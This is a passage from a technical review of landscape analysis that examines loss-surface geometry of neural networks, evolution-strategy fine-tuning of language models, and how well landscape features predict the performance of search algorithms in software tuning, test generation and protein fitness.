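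Theoretical support is stronger for the claim that poor minima become rare in larger networks than for the claim that minima in general do. Mehta and colleagues describe an analysis by Choromanska and colleagues that approximates a deep ReLU network with a model from statistical physics. In this model, minima and saddle points with few negative eigenvalues become exponentially rarer above a certain loss as the network grows. The result does not imply that there are few minima below that loss. Earlier work that applied the chemists' methods to handwritten digits found many minima arranged in a single funnel, with fairly low barriers on the way down to the best one.

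The evidence on depth conflicts more directly. *Geometry of energy landscapes and the optimizability of deep neural networks* (2018) argues mathematically that deeper networks have fewer stationary points and that their minima are closer together, but it does not test the first claim by counting. In direct searches of small networks with similar numbers of weights, those with three hidden layers had considerably more minima than those with two. The number of minima also rose when there were fewer training examples, so it depends on the data even for a fixed network.

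## Loss surfaces of large networks: curvature, connecting paths and perturbations

Counting minima becomes impractical long before a network reaches the size of a modern language model. With 7 billion weights, the Hessian has about 5 × 10^19 entries, and ten gradient walks per weight, as in the studies of small networks, would require 70 billion walks. Uniform sampling would almost never find a network that works. Researchers therefore start from weights reached by training and examine the surface around them. Their results describe only the regions that particular training runs visited.

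### Curvature at a point

For a small change δ to the weights θ, the change in loss is approximately

L(θ + δ) − L(θ) ≈ g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

where g is the gradient and H the Hessian. The largest eigenvalue of H, often called the sharpness, is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction. The trace is the sum of all the eigenvalues, so dividing it by the number of weights gives the average curvature.

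Neither number requires the full matrix. Software can calculate the product of H and a vector v from gradients alone, for example by comparing the gradient at θ with the gradient a tiny step away along v. The Lanczos algorithm uses a series of these products to find the largest eigenvalues. To estimate the trace, the analyst draws random vectors v whose entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and averages vᵀHv.

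Large curvatures of opposite sign can cancel in the Hessian trace, since eigenvalues of 100 and −100 add up to 0. The trace can also be negative at the end of training. *Landscaper* (Chen, Hadler and colleagues, 2026) reports a trace of about −8,611 for a trained network that predicts a molecular property, so that network had not reached a minimum.

Both numbers also depend on how the weights are scaled. For example, a network with two weights, a and b, might output their product ab and have the loss (ab − 1)². The settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give the same output and zero loss, but the largest Hessian eigenvalue is 4 at the first and about 200 at the second. The scaling symmetry of ReLU networks has the same effect.

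Sharpness is different from ruggedness. The function 1,000x² is very sharp but has one minimum and no bumps. Directions with Hessian eigenvalues near zero are closer to neutrality, because small moves along them hardly change the loss.

### Slices and what they hide

A slice shows the loss along one or two straight lines through a trained network. Xie, Geniesse and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Loss Landscapes from a Topology Perspective*, give the two-dimensional version as

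f(α₁, α₂) = L(θ + α₁δ₁ + α₂δ₂)

The directions δ₁ and δ₂ are either random or the eigenvectors with the largest Hessian eigenvalues. A random direction mostly shows the average curvature. If the Hessian of a million-weight network has one eigenvalue of 1,000 and the rest are 0, the curvature along a random direction of length 1 averages 0.001. The top eigenvectors have the opposite bias because they show the few directions in which the loss changes fastest.

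A slice can also show a barrier that is easy to go around. The function (x² + y² − 1)² is zero on the circle of radius 1 centered at the origin. Along the x-axis it has two minima, at −1 and 1, with a barrier of height 1 between them, but in the plane the circle connects them at zero loss. A slice can also hide a way down. Along the x-axis, x² − y² has a minimum at the origin, but from there it falls along the y-axis.

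Adding a direction to a slice of the loss surface can lower the pass between two points but never raise it, since every path in the smaller slice is still available. In a network that predicts the outcome of chemical reactions, Chen and colleagues found that basins that looked separate in a three-dimensional slice belonged to one valley in a five-dimensional slice. However, with 11 points per direction, a grid grows from 1,331 points in three dimensions to 161,051 in five. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that larger slices need sparser sampling, which can miss fine detail, including narrow barriers.

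Even the colour scale of a plot can change how complicated a loss surface looks. Xie and colleagues plotted a slice of the loss surface of ResNet-20, an image-recognition network, after removing the skip connections that carry signals past some of its layers. The surface looked simple until they clipped the most extreme values, which revealed complicated structure at a smaller scale.

### How curvature changes during pre-training

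Pre-training is the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. In *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tracked the largest Hessian eigenvalues and slices of the loss surface along a fixed random direction. They mainly used models with 93 million and 170 million weights, and repeated the curvature measurements on a 124-million-weight GPT-2 and models with up to 530 million weights.

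In the first phase, the largest eigenvalues started high and fell steeply, and the slices widened. In earlier studies of smaller networks, gradient descent had instead moved from flatter to sharper regions. The contrast depends partly on where the measurement starts. Zhou and colleagues note that sharpness is extremely low before training and jumps after the first update, but their curves leave out that initial point.

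Falling sharpness can explain why training usually begins with a warm-up, in which the learning rate (the factor that sets the step size) rises gradually. If the loss is λw²/2 and the learning rate is η, each step of gradient descent multiplies w by 1 − ηλ. With λ = 100, gradient descent reaches the minimum in one step at a rate of 0.01, but at 0.03 its distance from the minimum doubles with every step. Steps are stable only if η is below 2/λ, so a sharp region needs a low rate. When Zhou and colleagues cut the warm-up to 16 steps, the loss spiked or stalled near the end of the warm-up. The best warm-up length grew in proportion to the peak rate for peak rates from 2^−11 to 2^−8, but did not grow further at 2^−7.

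In the second phase, the shape of the surface depended on the batch size, which is the amount of text used for each step. After 20,480 steps, models trained on batches of 0.49 million tokens (words or pieces of words) were in wider basins with a higher loss. Those trained on 7.8 million tokens per step were in narrower basins with a lower loss. Zhou and colleagues explain this with a formula for the probability that noisy training ends up in basin i:

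P(i) ∝ exp(−Fᵢ/τ), where Fᵢ = Lᵢ + (τ/2) log det Hᵢ

Here Lᵢ is the loss at the bottom of the basin, Hᵢ is the Hessian there, and τ is the noise level, which is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. Suppose there is one weight and two basins, a deep one with a loss of 0.10 and a curvature of 100, and a wide one with a loss of 0.12 and a curvature of 1. The wide basin is about 3.7 times as likely as the deep one at τ = 0.02, but the deep one is about 15 times as likely as the wide one at τ = 0.004.

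The experiments support the role of the noise level. Dividing the learning rate by 16, multiplying the batch size by 16, or doing both by a factor of 4 produced nearly identical loss curves, while dividing the learning rate by 4 alone did not. The formula requires stronger assumptions, namely an extremely small learning rate and only positive eigenvalues of H at each minimum. If any eigenvalue is zero, which symmetries in neural networks often cause, log det H is minus infinity and the formula cannot compare basins.

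Zhou and colleagues do not relate their results to the four properties of fitness landscapes. Their wide basins resemble neutrality if small differences in fitness are ignored, since moderate random changes to the weights make the model only slightly worse.

### Barriers and connecting paths

Two training runs usually end at different weights. The height of a path between them is the highest loss along it. The loss barrier is the height of the lowest possible path minus the higher of the two end losses. A straight line is the simplest path to test, but as the circle shows, it can cross a region of high loss that a curved path avoids.

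Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, searched for curved paths with a method from chemistry called the Automated Nudged Elastic Band. It works as follows:

1. Place a chain of points between the two solutions.
2. Move each point downhill, but only at right angles to the chain, so that it does not slide back to one of the ends.
3. Pull the points along the chain with imaginary springs to keep them evenly spaced.
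4. Add points where the loss is high, and repeat.

Draxler and colleagues found paths with almost no barrier. Any such path sets an upper limit on the barrier, provided the loss does not jump between the sampled points. A failed search is weaker evidence, because the method may have missed a lower path.

Low paths make it unclear what a count of minima means. Gradient descents from different starts on the circle function end at different points, which the jackknife would count as separate minima. But these points all lie in one connected region of equal loss, which would be a single optimum under Horn and Goldberg's convention. A level path is also the continuous counterpart of a neutral network. Draxler and colleagues do not make these comparisons, and their result does not establish that a large network has only one basin, because it concerns solutions that training reached and a nearly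 level path may still contain shallow minima.

### Optimisers and the minima they reach

The training method can affect how well solutions are connected. Yu and Morozov (2026), in *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape*, compared stochastic gradient descent, using batches of 64 images, with a quasi-Newton method that estimates curvature from recent gradients, uses the whole training set at every step and searches for the best step length. They trained four kinds of network, each with tens of thousands of weights, on handwritten digits. They trained each network 75 times with each method and kept the 48 runs with the lowest training loss.

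To connect two solutions θ₁ and θ₂, they bent a straight line with ten sine waves:

θ(t) = tθ₁ + (1 − t)θ₂ + Σ bₙ sin(nπt), for t from 0 to 1

The sines are zero at both ends, so the end points stay fixed. Their algorithm adjusts the coefficients bₙ to reduce the sum of the losses at 50 points along the path and a small penalty for length. On the circle function, a single sine wave in the y-direction with a coefficient of 1 lowers the path from a height of 1 to about 0.09.

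Yu and Morozov tested 300 random pairs of solutions from each set. Paths between gradient-descent solutions had lower loss than paths between quasi-Newton solutions in three of the four networks, all but the autoencoder, which is trained to reproduce its input. The difference remained when training stopped at the lowest test loss. The quasi-Newton solutions also had lower training losses and were further apart. Training the quasi-Newton networks past the point of lowest test loss raised the loss along the paths in only two of the four, so overfitting did not always isolate a solution.

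Yu and Morozov report path heights without subtracting the end losses. For fully trained networks, subtracting them would widen the gap, because the quasi-Newton solutions have lower losses. A more serious problem is that widely separated solutions may need a more complicated path than ten sine waves can describe, so some of the extra height may come from the path-finder. The two training methods also differ in noise and the use of curvature, so the experiment can't identify which of these matters. Zhou and colleagues' results make noise a plausible cause, but those results come from much larger language models.

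Barrier height relates most closely to basin depth, and therefore to modality and to how easily a search can leave a local optimum. Yu and Morozov describe low barriers as a sign of smoother, more accessible regions, which is closer to searchability.

### Merge trees and persistence

Topological methods summarise all the minima and passes in a slice. If water filled the slice from below, a pool would appear at each minimum, and two pools would join when the water reached the lowest pass between them. A merge tree has one branch for each pool, and its branches join where the pools do. The tree resembles the disconnectivity graphs that Mehta and colleagues used, but it is computed from a grid of sampled points instead of a direct search for minima and saddle points.

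For the successive loss values 6, 1, 4, 0, 2 and 5, pools appear at losses of 0 and 1 and join at 4. The persistence of the shallower pool is 4 − 1 = 3, the depth of its basin.

Xie and colleagues state that persistence captures information about a landscape's ruggedness. The number of branches is the modality of the slice, though not of the full loss surface. In their experiments, removing the skip connections from ResNet-20 increased the number of saddle points but lowered the average persistence. In networks trained to solve a physics equation, both measures rose as the equation became harder. Average persistence alone therefore does not show whether a surface has become more complicated.

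Chen and colleagues combine the information into one score, the saddle-minimum average distance (SMAD). For n minima in a slice of M points, it is

SMAD = (1/n) · Σ (pᵢ/R) · (wᵢ/M)

Here pᵢ is the difference in loss between minimum i and the pass where its branch joins another, R is the range of losses in the slice, and wᵢ is the number of points that drain to minimum i. In the six-point example, the minimum at 1 has depth 3 and two points drain to it, while the minimum at 0 has depth 4 and four points drain to it. SMAD is therefore ½ × (3/6 × 2/6 + 4/6 × 4/6), or about 0.31.

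Chen and colleagues interpret a low score as a smooth landscape and a high one as sharp or separated basins. However, the formula already weights each minimum by its share of the points, then divides by the number of minima. Two minima, each with a relative depth of 0.5, give a score of 0.25, while 100 minima of the same depth give 0.005. With n minima, SMAD cannot exceed 1/n, so a very low score can come from a surface with many minima.

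Chen and colleagues trained three image-recognition networks, which scored 0.130 (well-fitted), 0.234 (underfitted) and 0.294 (overfitted). By the 1/n limit, the slice with the highest score had at most three minima. In ResNet-20, adding skip connections lowered SMAD by a factor of about 40, but without them its standard deviation across training runs was larger than its mean.

SMAD and curvature disagreed most clearly in a BERT language model. Between steps 20,000 and 40,000 of one of five training runs, the Hessian trace rose from about 534 to 5,413 and the largest eigenvalue from 5.5 to 24.1, while SMAD fell from 0.107 to 0.065. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model had moved into a steeper but simpler basin, and their contour plots do look smoother. Some of the fall in SMAD may come from its formula, since a steeper basin increases the range R, which lowers SMAD even if the barriers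 stay the same.

### Fine-tuning with random perturbations

Instead of drawing a slice, a search can test random changes to all the weights and use the results to improve the network. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, did this with language models of about 0.5 to 8 billion weights. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a particular task. Here the task was Countdown, which asks for an arithmetic expression that combines given numbers to reach a target. Fitness is a reward to be maximised, and each iteration has three steps:

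1. Make N = 30 copies of the current model, the parent, and add random noise σεᵢ to all the weights of copy i. The entries of εᵢ come from a standard normal distribution.
2. Measure each copy's reward, subtract the average and divide by the standard deviation. Call the result Zᵢ.
3. Change the parent's weights by (α/N) Σ Zᵢεᵢ, where α sets the step size.

The parent moves towards copies that did better than average and away from those that did worse. No step requires a gradient. The evolution strategy raised the accuracy of Qwen-2.5-7B from 31.2% to 66.8%, while two standard reinforcement-learning methods, PPO and GRPO, raised it to 55.1% and 54.2%. It raised the accuracy of LLaMA-3.1-8B from 8.1% to 61.2%, compared with at most 51.3% for the other methods. Qiu and colleagues used the same settings for every evolution-strategy run but tuned the other methods separately for each model.

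Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026) prove in *Recoverable but Not Stationary* that, as long as the reward is locally linear, adding random noise of standard deviation σ to every weight changes the reward by an amount with standard deviation σ|g|, where g is the gradient. This result doesn't depend on the number of weights, m. The slope in a random direction is only about 1/√m of the steepest slope, but the perturbation has a length of about σ√m, so the two factors of √m cancel. Even thirty perturbed copies can therefore find an improvement in billions of dimensions. For large N, the best of N perturbations gains about σ|g|√(2 log N).

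Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, found that the method can improve the parent even when no copy beats it, although that theorem suggests that it works by finding better copies. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B on Countdown and small Sudoku puzzles, with 30 copies per step, σ = 0.001 and a fixed set of 800 problems. At first many copies beat the parent. Partway through training the fraction fell to about zero, yet the parent kept improving. The same happened with another language model, OLMo 2 7B, and with an image-recognition network of 60,000 weights.

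Two further experiments on Sudoku distinguish between the possible causes. When σ was reduced to 0.0001 or 0.00025, more copies beat the parent, but progress was much slower. Moving the parent a shorter step in only the best copy's direction also improved it, but less than averaging all 30 did.

The parent also moves a long way in directions that do not matter. Dailey and colleagues calculate that each update moves it about 15,000 times as far sideways as along the gradient. This resembles drift on a neutral network, but only at small scales. By the same calculation, an update has a length of about 8, while a copy is about 84 from the parent and performs much worse.

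### A quadratic example

A simple reward function shows how every copy can be worse while their average direction is still useful. Suppose the reward curves downwards equally in all m directions, so that a change δ alters it by

g·δ − (λ/2)|δ|²

Curvature makes a copy at δ = σε lose λσ²m/2 on average. With m = 10,000, λ = 1, |g| = 1 and σ = 0.01, this average loss is 0.5, while the gradient typically adds or subtracts only 0.01. To beat the parent, a copy would need a component along the gradient about 50 standard deviations above average, which practically never happens.

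All the copies share the loss of about 0.5, so subtracting the average reward removes most of it. The remaining differences are partly due to the gradient, and the weighted average preserves that signal while the sideways parts of the perturbations largely cancel. With N = 30 and α = 0.002, the update is about 27 times shorter than a copy's perturbation, so its loss from curvature is about 750 times smaller, or 0.0007. The update gains about 0.0016 from the gradient, so the parent improves by about 0.001.

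With exact rewards, a smaller σ would work slightly better. But Dailey and colleagues found that accuracy also fluctuates over distances much shorter than the perturbations, and they treat these fluctuations as measurement noise. In landscape terms, this is ruggedness at a small scale. If the noise has standard deviation s, the parent's expected improvement is approximately

αρ|g| − α²λm/(2N), where ρ = |g| / √(|g|² + σ²λ²m/2 + s²/σ²)

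The factor ρ is the correlation between the copies' measured rewards and their movement along the gradient. Noise can hide the gradient when σ is small, and differences in curvature can hide it when σ is large. The table uses the same example with s = 0.01.

| σ | Average change in a copy's reward | Copies with a higher true reward | Expected change in the parent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | −0.00005 | 31% | −0.0006 |
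| 0.001 | −0.005 | almost none | −0.0005 |
| 0.01 | −0.5 | none | +0.0006 |
| 0.1 | −50 | none | −0.0004 |

At this value of α, only one setting improves the parent, and at that setting no copy is better than the parent. With σ = 0.0001, a much smaller α would allow progress, but the best possible gain per step would be about 4,000 times smaller than with σ = 0.01.

Dailey and colleagues do not mention escape probability, but the fraction of copies that beat the parent is the escape probability at a single point. In this example, changing only σ takes it from 31% to zero at the same point, and the search does worse when it is higher. Escape probability suits a search that moves to one better neighbour at a time. An evolution strategy combines its copies into one update instead of moving to any of them, so the update is the relevant step. At σ = 0.01, about nine updates in ten improve the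 parent, although the measured escape probability is zero.

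## How well the measures predict search performance

Escape probability is a poor predictor of how well evolution strategies perform because it describes a different kind of step from the one they take. Even a measure designed for the right kind of step can fail, and complexity theory explains why no measure that is fast to compute can always predict performance.

### A limit on fast measures

In 2007 Jun He, Colin Reeves, Carsten Witt and Xin Yao studied measures that predict, exactly or approximately, how long a search will take to find the optimum. They proved that no such measure can be both calculated in polynomial time and right for every fitness function unless P = NP or BPP = NP. Polynomial time means that the calculation time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. P contains the yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, and NP contains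 those for which it can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. BPP is like P, but its algorithms may use random numbers and have a small chance of error. Most researchers believe that both equations are false.

A simple example shows where the difficulty comes from. Take a logical formula with n variables and strings of 2n bits, where the first half of a string assigns a value to each variable. Fitness is 2n + 1 if the first half satisfies the formula and the second half is all 0s. Otherwise, it is the number of 1s. If no assignment satisfies the formula, fitness is always the number of 1s, and a hill climber soon reaches the top. If some assignment does, the optimum has all 0s in its second half, and the climber moves away from it. With n = 50, fewer than one climb in ten trillion would find it.

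A measure that always distinguished these two cases would also determine whether the formula can be satisfied, which is NP-complete. Even a rough estimate of the running time would be enough, because the two times are so different.

The theorem does not rule out measures that work on most functions, or on every function of a restricted kind. For example, if each clause contained only two variables, a fast algorithm could check whether the formula can be satisfied, and the difficulty of the search would be predictable again.

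### From one score to a profile

Individual measures fail on different problems. Counting peaks makes the bumpy version of the 1s-counting function look hard, fitness distance correlation (FDC) misjudges Altenberg's crossover problem, and autocorrelation is the same for every symmetric travelling salesman problem of a given size. Researchers therefore began describing each problem with a profile of several measures instead of a single hardness score. Malan's two surveys together list 33 techniques. *A Survey of Advances in Landscape Analysis for Optimisation* recommends choosing techniques based on the problem and the purpose of the analysis.

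For continuous problems, the best-known approach is exploratory landscape analysis (ELA), which Olaf Mersmann and colleagues introduced in 2011. The analyst draws a sample and calculates many numerical features from it. Different features describe the distribution of fitness values, the curvature, the results of short local searches, and how well a simple model fits the sample. For example, a quadratic curve explains all the variation in x² but only about half of the variation in the one-dimensional Rastrigin function between −5.12 and 5.12. According to Huang and colleagues, the software package flacco offers 17 sets of such features.

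Profiles can help to choose an algorithm for a new problem:

1. Run each candidate algorithm on a collection of training problems and record its performance.
2. Sample each training problem and calculate its features.
3. Train a model to predict performance from the features.
4. Calculate the same features for the new problem and run the algorithm with the best predicted performance.

This is worthwhile only if different algorithms win on different problems and if a better choice saves more evaluations than the sample uses.

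The 2021 survey describes several successes. Bischl and colleagues used ELA features to choose among four numerical optimisers, and their model picked the best or nearly the best one on new problem instances. Liefooghe and colleagues chose among three algorithms for problems with several objectives and identified the best one in more than 98.4% of cases. Malan and Engelbrecht trained decision trees to predict when seven versions of particle swarm optimisation would fail, and five of the trees were more than 90% accurate on test problems.

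The accuracy of a model that predicts search performance from landscape features depends on the test problems. If an algorithm fails on 90% of them, a model that always predicts failure is 90% accurate without using any features. Accuracy can also be high because the test problems closely resemble the training problems. A more demanding test leaves a whole family of problems out of the training data and tests the model on that family.

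### A selection study on software settings

Chen, Liang and Chen (2025), in *Evaluating Useful Surrogate Models for Configuration Tuning Beyond Accuracy*, ran a test of this kind on configuration tuning, the search for software settings that give the best performance. Measuring one configuration can take hours, so many tuners (the search programs) use a surrogate model, which predicts performance from earlier measurements. The most accurate model often does not lead to the best settings. The study covered 18 systems, including databases and file compressors, with 160 combinations of 10 models and 16 tuners per system.

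Chen and colleagues used eight landscape features. Four describe the whole landscape:

- FDC
- the distance from the best sampled configuration to the global optimum
- the skewness of the performance values, or how lopsided their distribution is
- their kurtosis, or how much of the distribution lies in a sharp peak and long tails

The other four describe local structure:

- the share of configurations that are local optima
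- the correlation length
- the first entropic measure (FEM)
- nearest-better clustering, which compares the distance to the nearest better configuration with the distance to the nearest configuration of any quality

The hypothesis was that a useful model preserves the overall shape of the real landscape but has less severe local optima. On 14 of the 18 systems, the models favoured by a rule based on this hypothesis led to better settings on average. If each system were a coin toss, 14 or more successes would occur about 1.5% of the time. But the advantage was sometimes small. On the Apache web server, the favoured model won 51% to 61% of comparisons, depending on how the rule combined the features.

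The study then trained a program called Model4Tune to rank the combinations of model and tuner. Its inputs were two landscape features, two measures of the model's accuracy and a description of the tuner. The study trained it on 17 systems, used it to rank the combinations for the remaining one, and repeated this for every system. Model4Tune needs some measured configurations from a new system, but no tuner runs.

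Half of the tuners are sequential, meaning they update their model as they search. For these, Model4Tune beat a random ranking in 118 of 144 comparisons, and its first choice was in the better half of the true ranking 73% of the time, compared with about 52% for a random ranking. But on Apache and the data-processing system Hadoop, the first choice was in the worse half in all 30 repetitions. For the other tuners, which use a fixed model, Model4Tune won 114 of 144 comparisons.

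The 144 comparisons are not independent, because they come from only 18 systems, each scored in eight overlapping ways. Chen and colleagues selected the two landscape features that gave the best predictions in their experiments, so the results may be worse on other systems. One of the two features was kurtosis for sequential tuners and skewness for the others. Neither depends on which configurations are neighbours, so shuffling all the performance values over the landscape would not change them. Model4Tune also used accuracy and tuner type, so the fact that it beat a random ranking does not establish how much the landscape features contributed.

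### Shifts, noise and sample size

A trained model is reliable only if its features are stable. The 2021 survey cites work by Muñoz and colleagues, who found that shifting a function could change some measures abruptly and severely. Škvorc and colleagues found that shifting or rescaling a function changes many ELA features.

Shifting or rescaling a function can change its measured features. Between −5 and 5, a straight line explains none of the variation in x² but 94% of the variation in (x − 5)², which is the same function with its minimum moved to x = 5. A hill climber can easily minimize both. A selection model trained on functions with central minima could therefore misclassify the same functions after a shift. Rescaling fitness changes any feature measured in fitness units, such as the average estimated gradient, even though the order of the solutions stays the same.

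Noise in the fitness values causes other errors. Scott and De Jong found some measures very sensitive to noise and difficult to correct efficiently. Measuring neutrality is an extreme case, since even tiny random errors break exact ties. FEM is 0 on a completely flat landscape, but adding independent uniform noise, however small, raises it to about 0.89, the value for a random landscape.

The sampling method matters too. In studies of the quadratic assignment problem, neutral walks gave more insight into difficulty than random walks did. Local optima networks sampled with iterated local search also predicted performance better than networks sampled by a random method.

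Muñoz and colleagues found evidence of a "curse of modality", in which the necessary sample size grows with the number of local optima rather than with the number of dimensions. The one-dimensional Rastrigin function has 11 local minima between −5.12 and 5.12 but 61 between −30 and 30. A sample needs several points per minimum to reveal them, so the wider range needs about 5.5 times as many points, even though the function still has only one variable. The number of optima is usually unknown, so it is difficult to choose a sample size in advance.

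*Revealing Domain-Spatiality Patterns for Configuration Tuning* (Ye, Liang and colleagues, 2026), another study of configuration tuning, directly tested how sample size affects the measures. It took complete measurements of the file compressor 7z and the compiler LLVM, drew samples of 50%, 25% and 5%, and recalculated the measures. A configuration counted as a local optimum if no neighbour in the sample was better. When neighbours differed in one option, as is usual, local optima appeared thousands of times as common in the 5% sample of LLVM as in the complete data.

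A small sample of a landscape can make a configuration look like a local optimum when it isn't one, because the sample omits most of the configuration's neighbours. If a configuration has ten better neighbours, a 5% sample misses all ten with probability 0.95^10, or about 60%. A 50% sample misses all ten only about once in a thousand times.

Ye and colleagues reduced the error by increasing the neighbourhood radius until the average number of neighbours matched the number of options. The results for 7z were:

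| Data used | Radius | Share of local optima | Global optimum's basin |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 0.18% | 15.4% |
| 50% | 1 | 0.76% | 2.1% |
| 25% | 1 | 4.0% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 1 | 43% | 0% |
| 5% | 2 | 0.93% | 13.5% |

The 5% sample with a radius of 2 came much closer to the true values than the 25% sample with a radius of 1. The adjustment rule left the radius at 1 for the 25% sample, so the rule does not reliably correct the error. FDC was more stable, staying close to its true value in all three samples even when Ye and colleagues measured distance to the best sampled configuration instead of the true optimum.

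Huang and colleagues tested their landscape software, GraphFLA, on an NK landscape with N = 15 and K = 7. They describe most of the features they tested as highly robust. Removing half of the solutions barely changed the frequency of reciprocal sign epistasis, which fell from 0.189 to 0.177. But it cut the autocorrelation from 0.115 to 0.055 and halved the estimated accessibility of the global optimum. They expected the drop in accessibility, because removing solutions destroyed many of the paths to the optimum.

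The noise test suggests that the autocorrelation estimate was unstable even without missing data. Adding noise with a standard deviation 1% as large as that of fitness lowered the estimate by 16%, from 0.115 to 0.097. Noise that small should lower it by only about 0.01%, so most of the fall must have another cause, probably random variation between walks. The original estimate is also far below the 0.47 given by Weinberger's formula, so GraphFLA's autocorrelation may not be comparable with values from other studies.

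### Predicting success in test generation

Sahin and colleagues compared landscape measures with search results in their study of 7,029 branches of code, where autocorrelation and information content had given conflicting results. They used four measures of correlation and information content and two of neutrality. Neutrality distance is the longest stretch without a change in fitness, as a share of the walk's length. Neutrality volume is the number of separate level stretches divided by the number of steps, so a low value means high neutrality.

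They compared the random walk with EvoMaster's default search algorithm, running each 30 times. A branch was "easy" if both methods covered it in at least half of their runs, and "hard" if neither did. The table gives the averages for easy branches, hard branches, and branches that only one method covered that often.

| Group | Branches | Autocorrelation | Neutrality distance | Information content |
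|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1,429 | 0.763 | 0.651 | 0.099 |
| Only the search succeeded | 1,047 | 0.908 | 0.923 | 0.029 |
| Hard | 4,437 | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.005 |
| Only the random walk succeeded | 116 | 0.787 | 0.639 | 0.090 |

Searches succeeded less often on flatter landscapes. The rank correlation with success was −0.58 for both autocorrelation and neutrality distance, and between 0.59 and 0.61 for the other four measures. More rugged landscapes were easier to search, contrary to the usual expectation. On a mostly flat landscape, almost any variation in fitness gives the search some information. Bosman and colleagues also found their lowest errors on rugged surfaces in the weight-elimination study, though for different reasons.

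The six correlations are so similar in size that the measures may mostly reflect the same property, how often fitness changes. Part of their correlation with success may also result from how fitness is defined. Fitness is 0 whenever a test does not reach the branch, so a branch that random tests often reach produces more changes in fitness and is also easier to cover. The measures were less useful for choosing between the two methods, because branches where only the random walk succeeded had almost the same values as easy ones. The study also excluded 2,008 branches that neither method covered, so it did not test whether the measures could identify the hardest cases.

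Sahin and colleagues traced most of the plateaus to checks for missing values and conditions that only test whether a value is true or false. If a branch requires x to equal 42, the search can use the distance |x − 42| to measure how close x is, but a true-or-false condition provides no such distance.

Sahin and colleagues replicated a 2020 study by Albunian, Fraser and Sudholt on unit tests, which call small pieces of code directly. In both studies, hard branches had more neutrality than easy ones. But density-basin information, which measures the variety of smooth and flat stretches, was between 0.87 and 0.96 in the original study and between 0.002 and 0.043 in the replication. Sahin and colleagues checked their code and found no error, and the original raw data were no longer available.

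The original study reports density-basin information of 0.96 for hard branches, which is hard to reconcile with the usual formula. The longest flat stretch covered 51.6% of a walk on average, and if more than half of all pairs of steps are flat, density-basin information cannot exceed about 0.94. The study may therefore have calculated one of the two measures differently.

### Comparing tuners on different landscapes

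In their main analysis, Ye and colleagues measured FDC, autocorrelation, basin sizes, and the number and quality of local optima for nine software systems with 93 workloads, such as files to compress. They then compared four tuners on one workload per system, with 30 runs each. The tuners were random search, hill climbing, a genetic algorithm and TPE, which models where good and bad configurations lie.

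On the five systems with smooth landscapes, where autocorrelation was at least 0.5, hill climbing slowly but steadily reached good configurations, and TPE did comparably well. On three moderately rugged systems, both did worse than random search and the genetic algorithm. This fits the expectation that local search needs a smooth landscape and that a smooth landscape is easier to model.

The ninth system, the file compressor Lrzip, did not fit. Its median autocorrelation was about zero and 10.5% of its configurations were local optima, yet all four tuners quickly found good settings. The quality of the optima explains why. Ye and colleagues measured it as

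quality = (average of all configurations − average of local optima) / (average of all configurations − global optimum)

where lower values, such as shorter running times, are better. If the average configuration takes 10 seconds, the average local optimum 5.2 and the best configuration 5, the quality is 4.8/5, or 0.96. This is also Lrzip's median score, so getting stuck at a local optimum usually cost little. The data contained only 190 configurations of Lrzip, which made the search easier still.

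Ye and colleagues also tested whether settings found for one workload help with the next. Starting a genetic algorithm from the previous workload's final population gave significantly better results than a fresh start on 63 of the 93 workloads, and significantly worse on six. They attribute the improvement to similarity between the workloads' landscapes, and suggest that transfer helps less when the landscapes vary.

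Autocorrelation does not support this explanation. It varied most between workloads on the image converter DConvert, where transfer helped on 10 of 12 workloads, and least on the video encoder x264, where transfer helped on only four of nine. The size of the global optimum's basin fits somewhat better, since it varied most on the logic solver Z3, where transfer helped on only two of 12 workloads. But this match is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance, because the measure was chosen after the results were known.

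### Predicting biological fitness

Huang and colleagues studied a related problem with models that predict the fitness of DNA, RNA and protein sequences. A model's performance can vary widely between tasks, which its average score doesn't show. On ProteinGym, a collection of 217 protein datasets, the model with the highest average score came first on only 14. GraphFLA calculates 20 features of ruggedness, neutrality, navigability and epistasis that may explain such differences.

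One study compared landscape features with the accuracy of Evo2, a model trained on DNA sequences, on 155 landscapes with measurements for every combination of the chosen mutations. Half of the features had a rank correlation with Evo2's accuracy above 0.6 in absolute value. Evo2 was less accurate on landscapes that were more rugged, more neutral or harder to navigate.

The features also helped distinguish between models with similar average scores. On ProteinGym, the protein models VenusREM and ProSST had average rank correlations with measured fitness of 0.518 and 0.507. ProSST tended to do better where reciprocal sign epistasis was below 0.1, and VenusREM did better where it was above 0.15. Both models make predictions for a dataset without training on it. They beat Kermut, which does train on it, only on highly navigable landscapes with an FDC of about −0.7. On a landscape with an FDC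 of 0.23, Kermut's rank correlation was 0.53 higher than VenusREM's.

These relationships may not be entirely due to the shape of the landscapes. Measurement errors make a landscape look more rugged and also limit how well any model can match the data, so noisy experiments could produce some of the same correlations. The 155 landscapes also include DNA, RNA and proteins, which may differ in how hard they are to model for other reasons. Many features require fitness measurements across much of the landscape, so they are more useful for explaining a model's accuracy afterwards than for choosing a model before an experiment.

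Huang and colleagues simulated directed evolution, a laboratory method that repeatedly mutates a protein and keeps improved versions, on 20 protein landscapes. Each landscape covered every combination of amino acids at three or four positions, up to 160,000 variants. They ran a simple greedy search with 100 random starts on each landscape. It usually came close to the global optimum on smooth landscapes but did worse on rugged ones with more epistasis. Searches guided by machine learning also did worse as reciprocal sign epistasis increased, but the more advanced versions were less affected.
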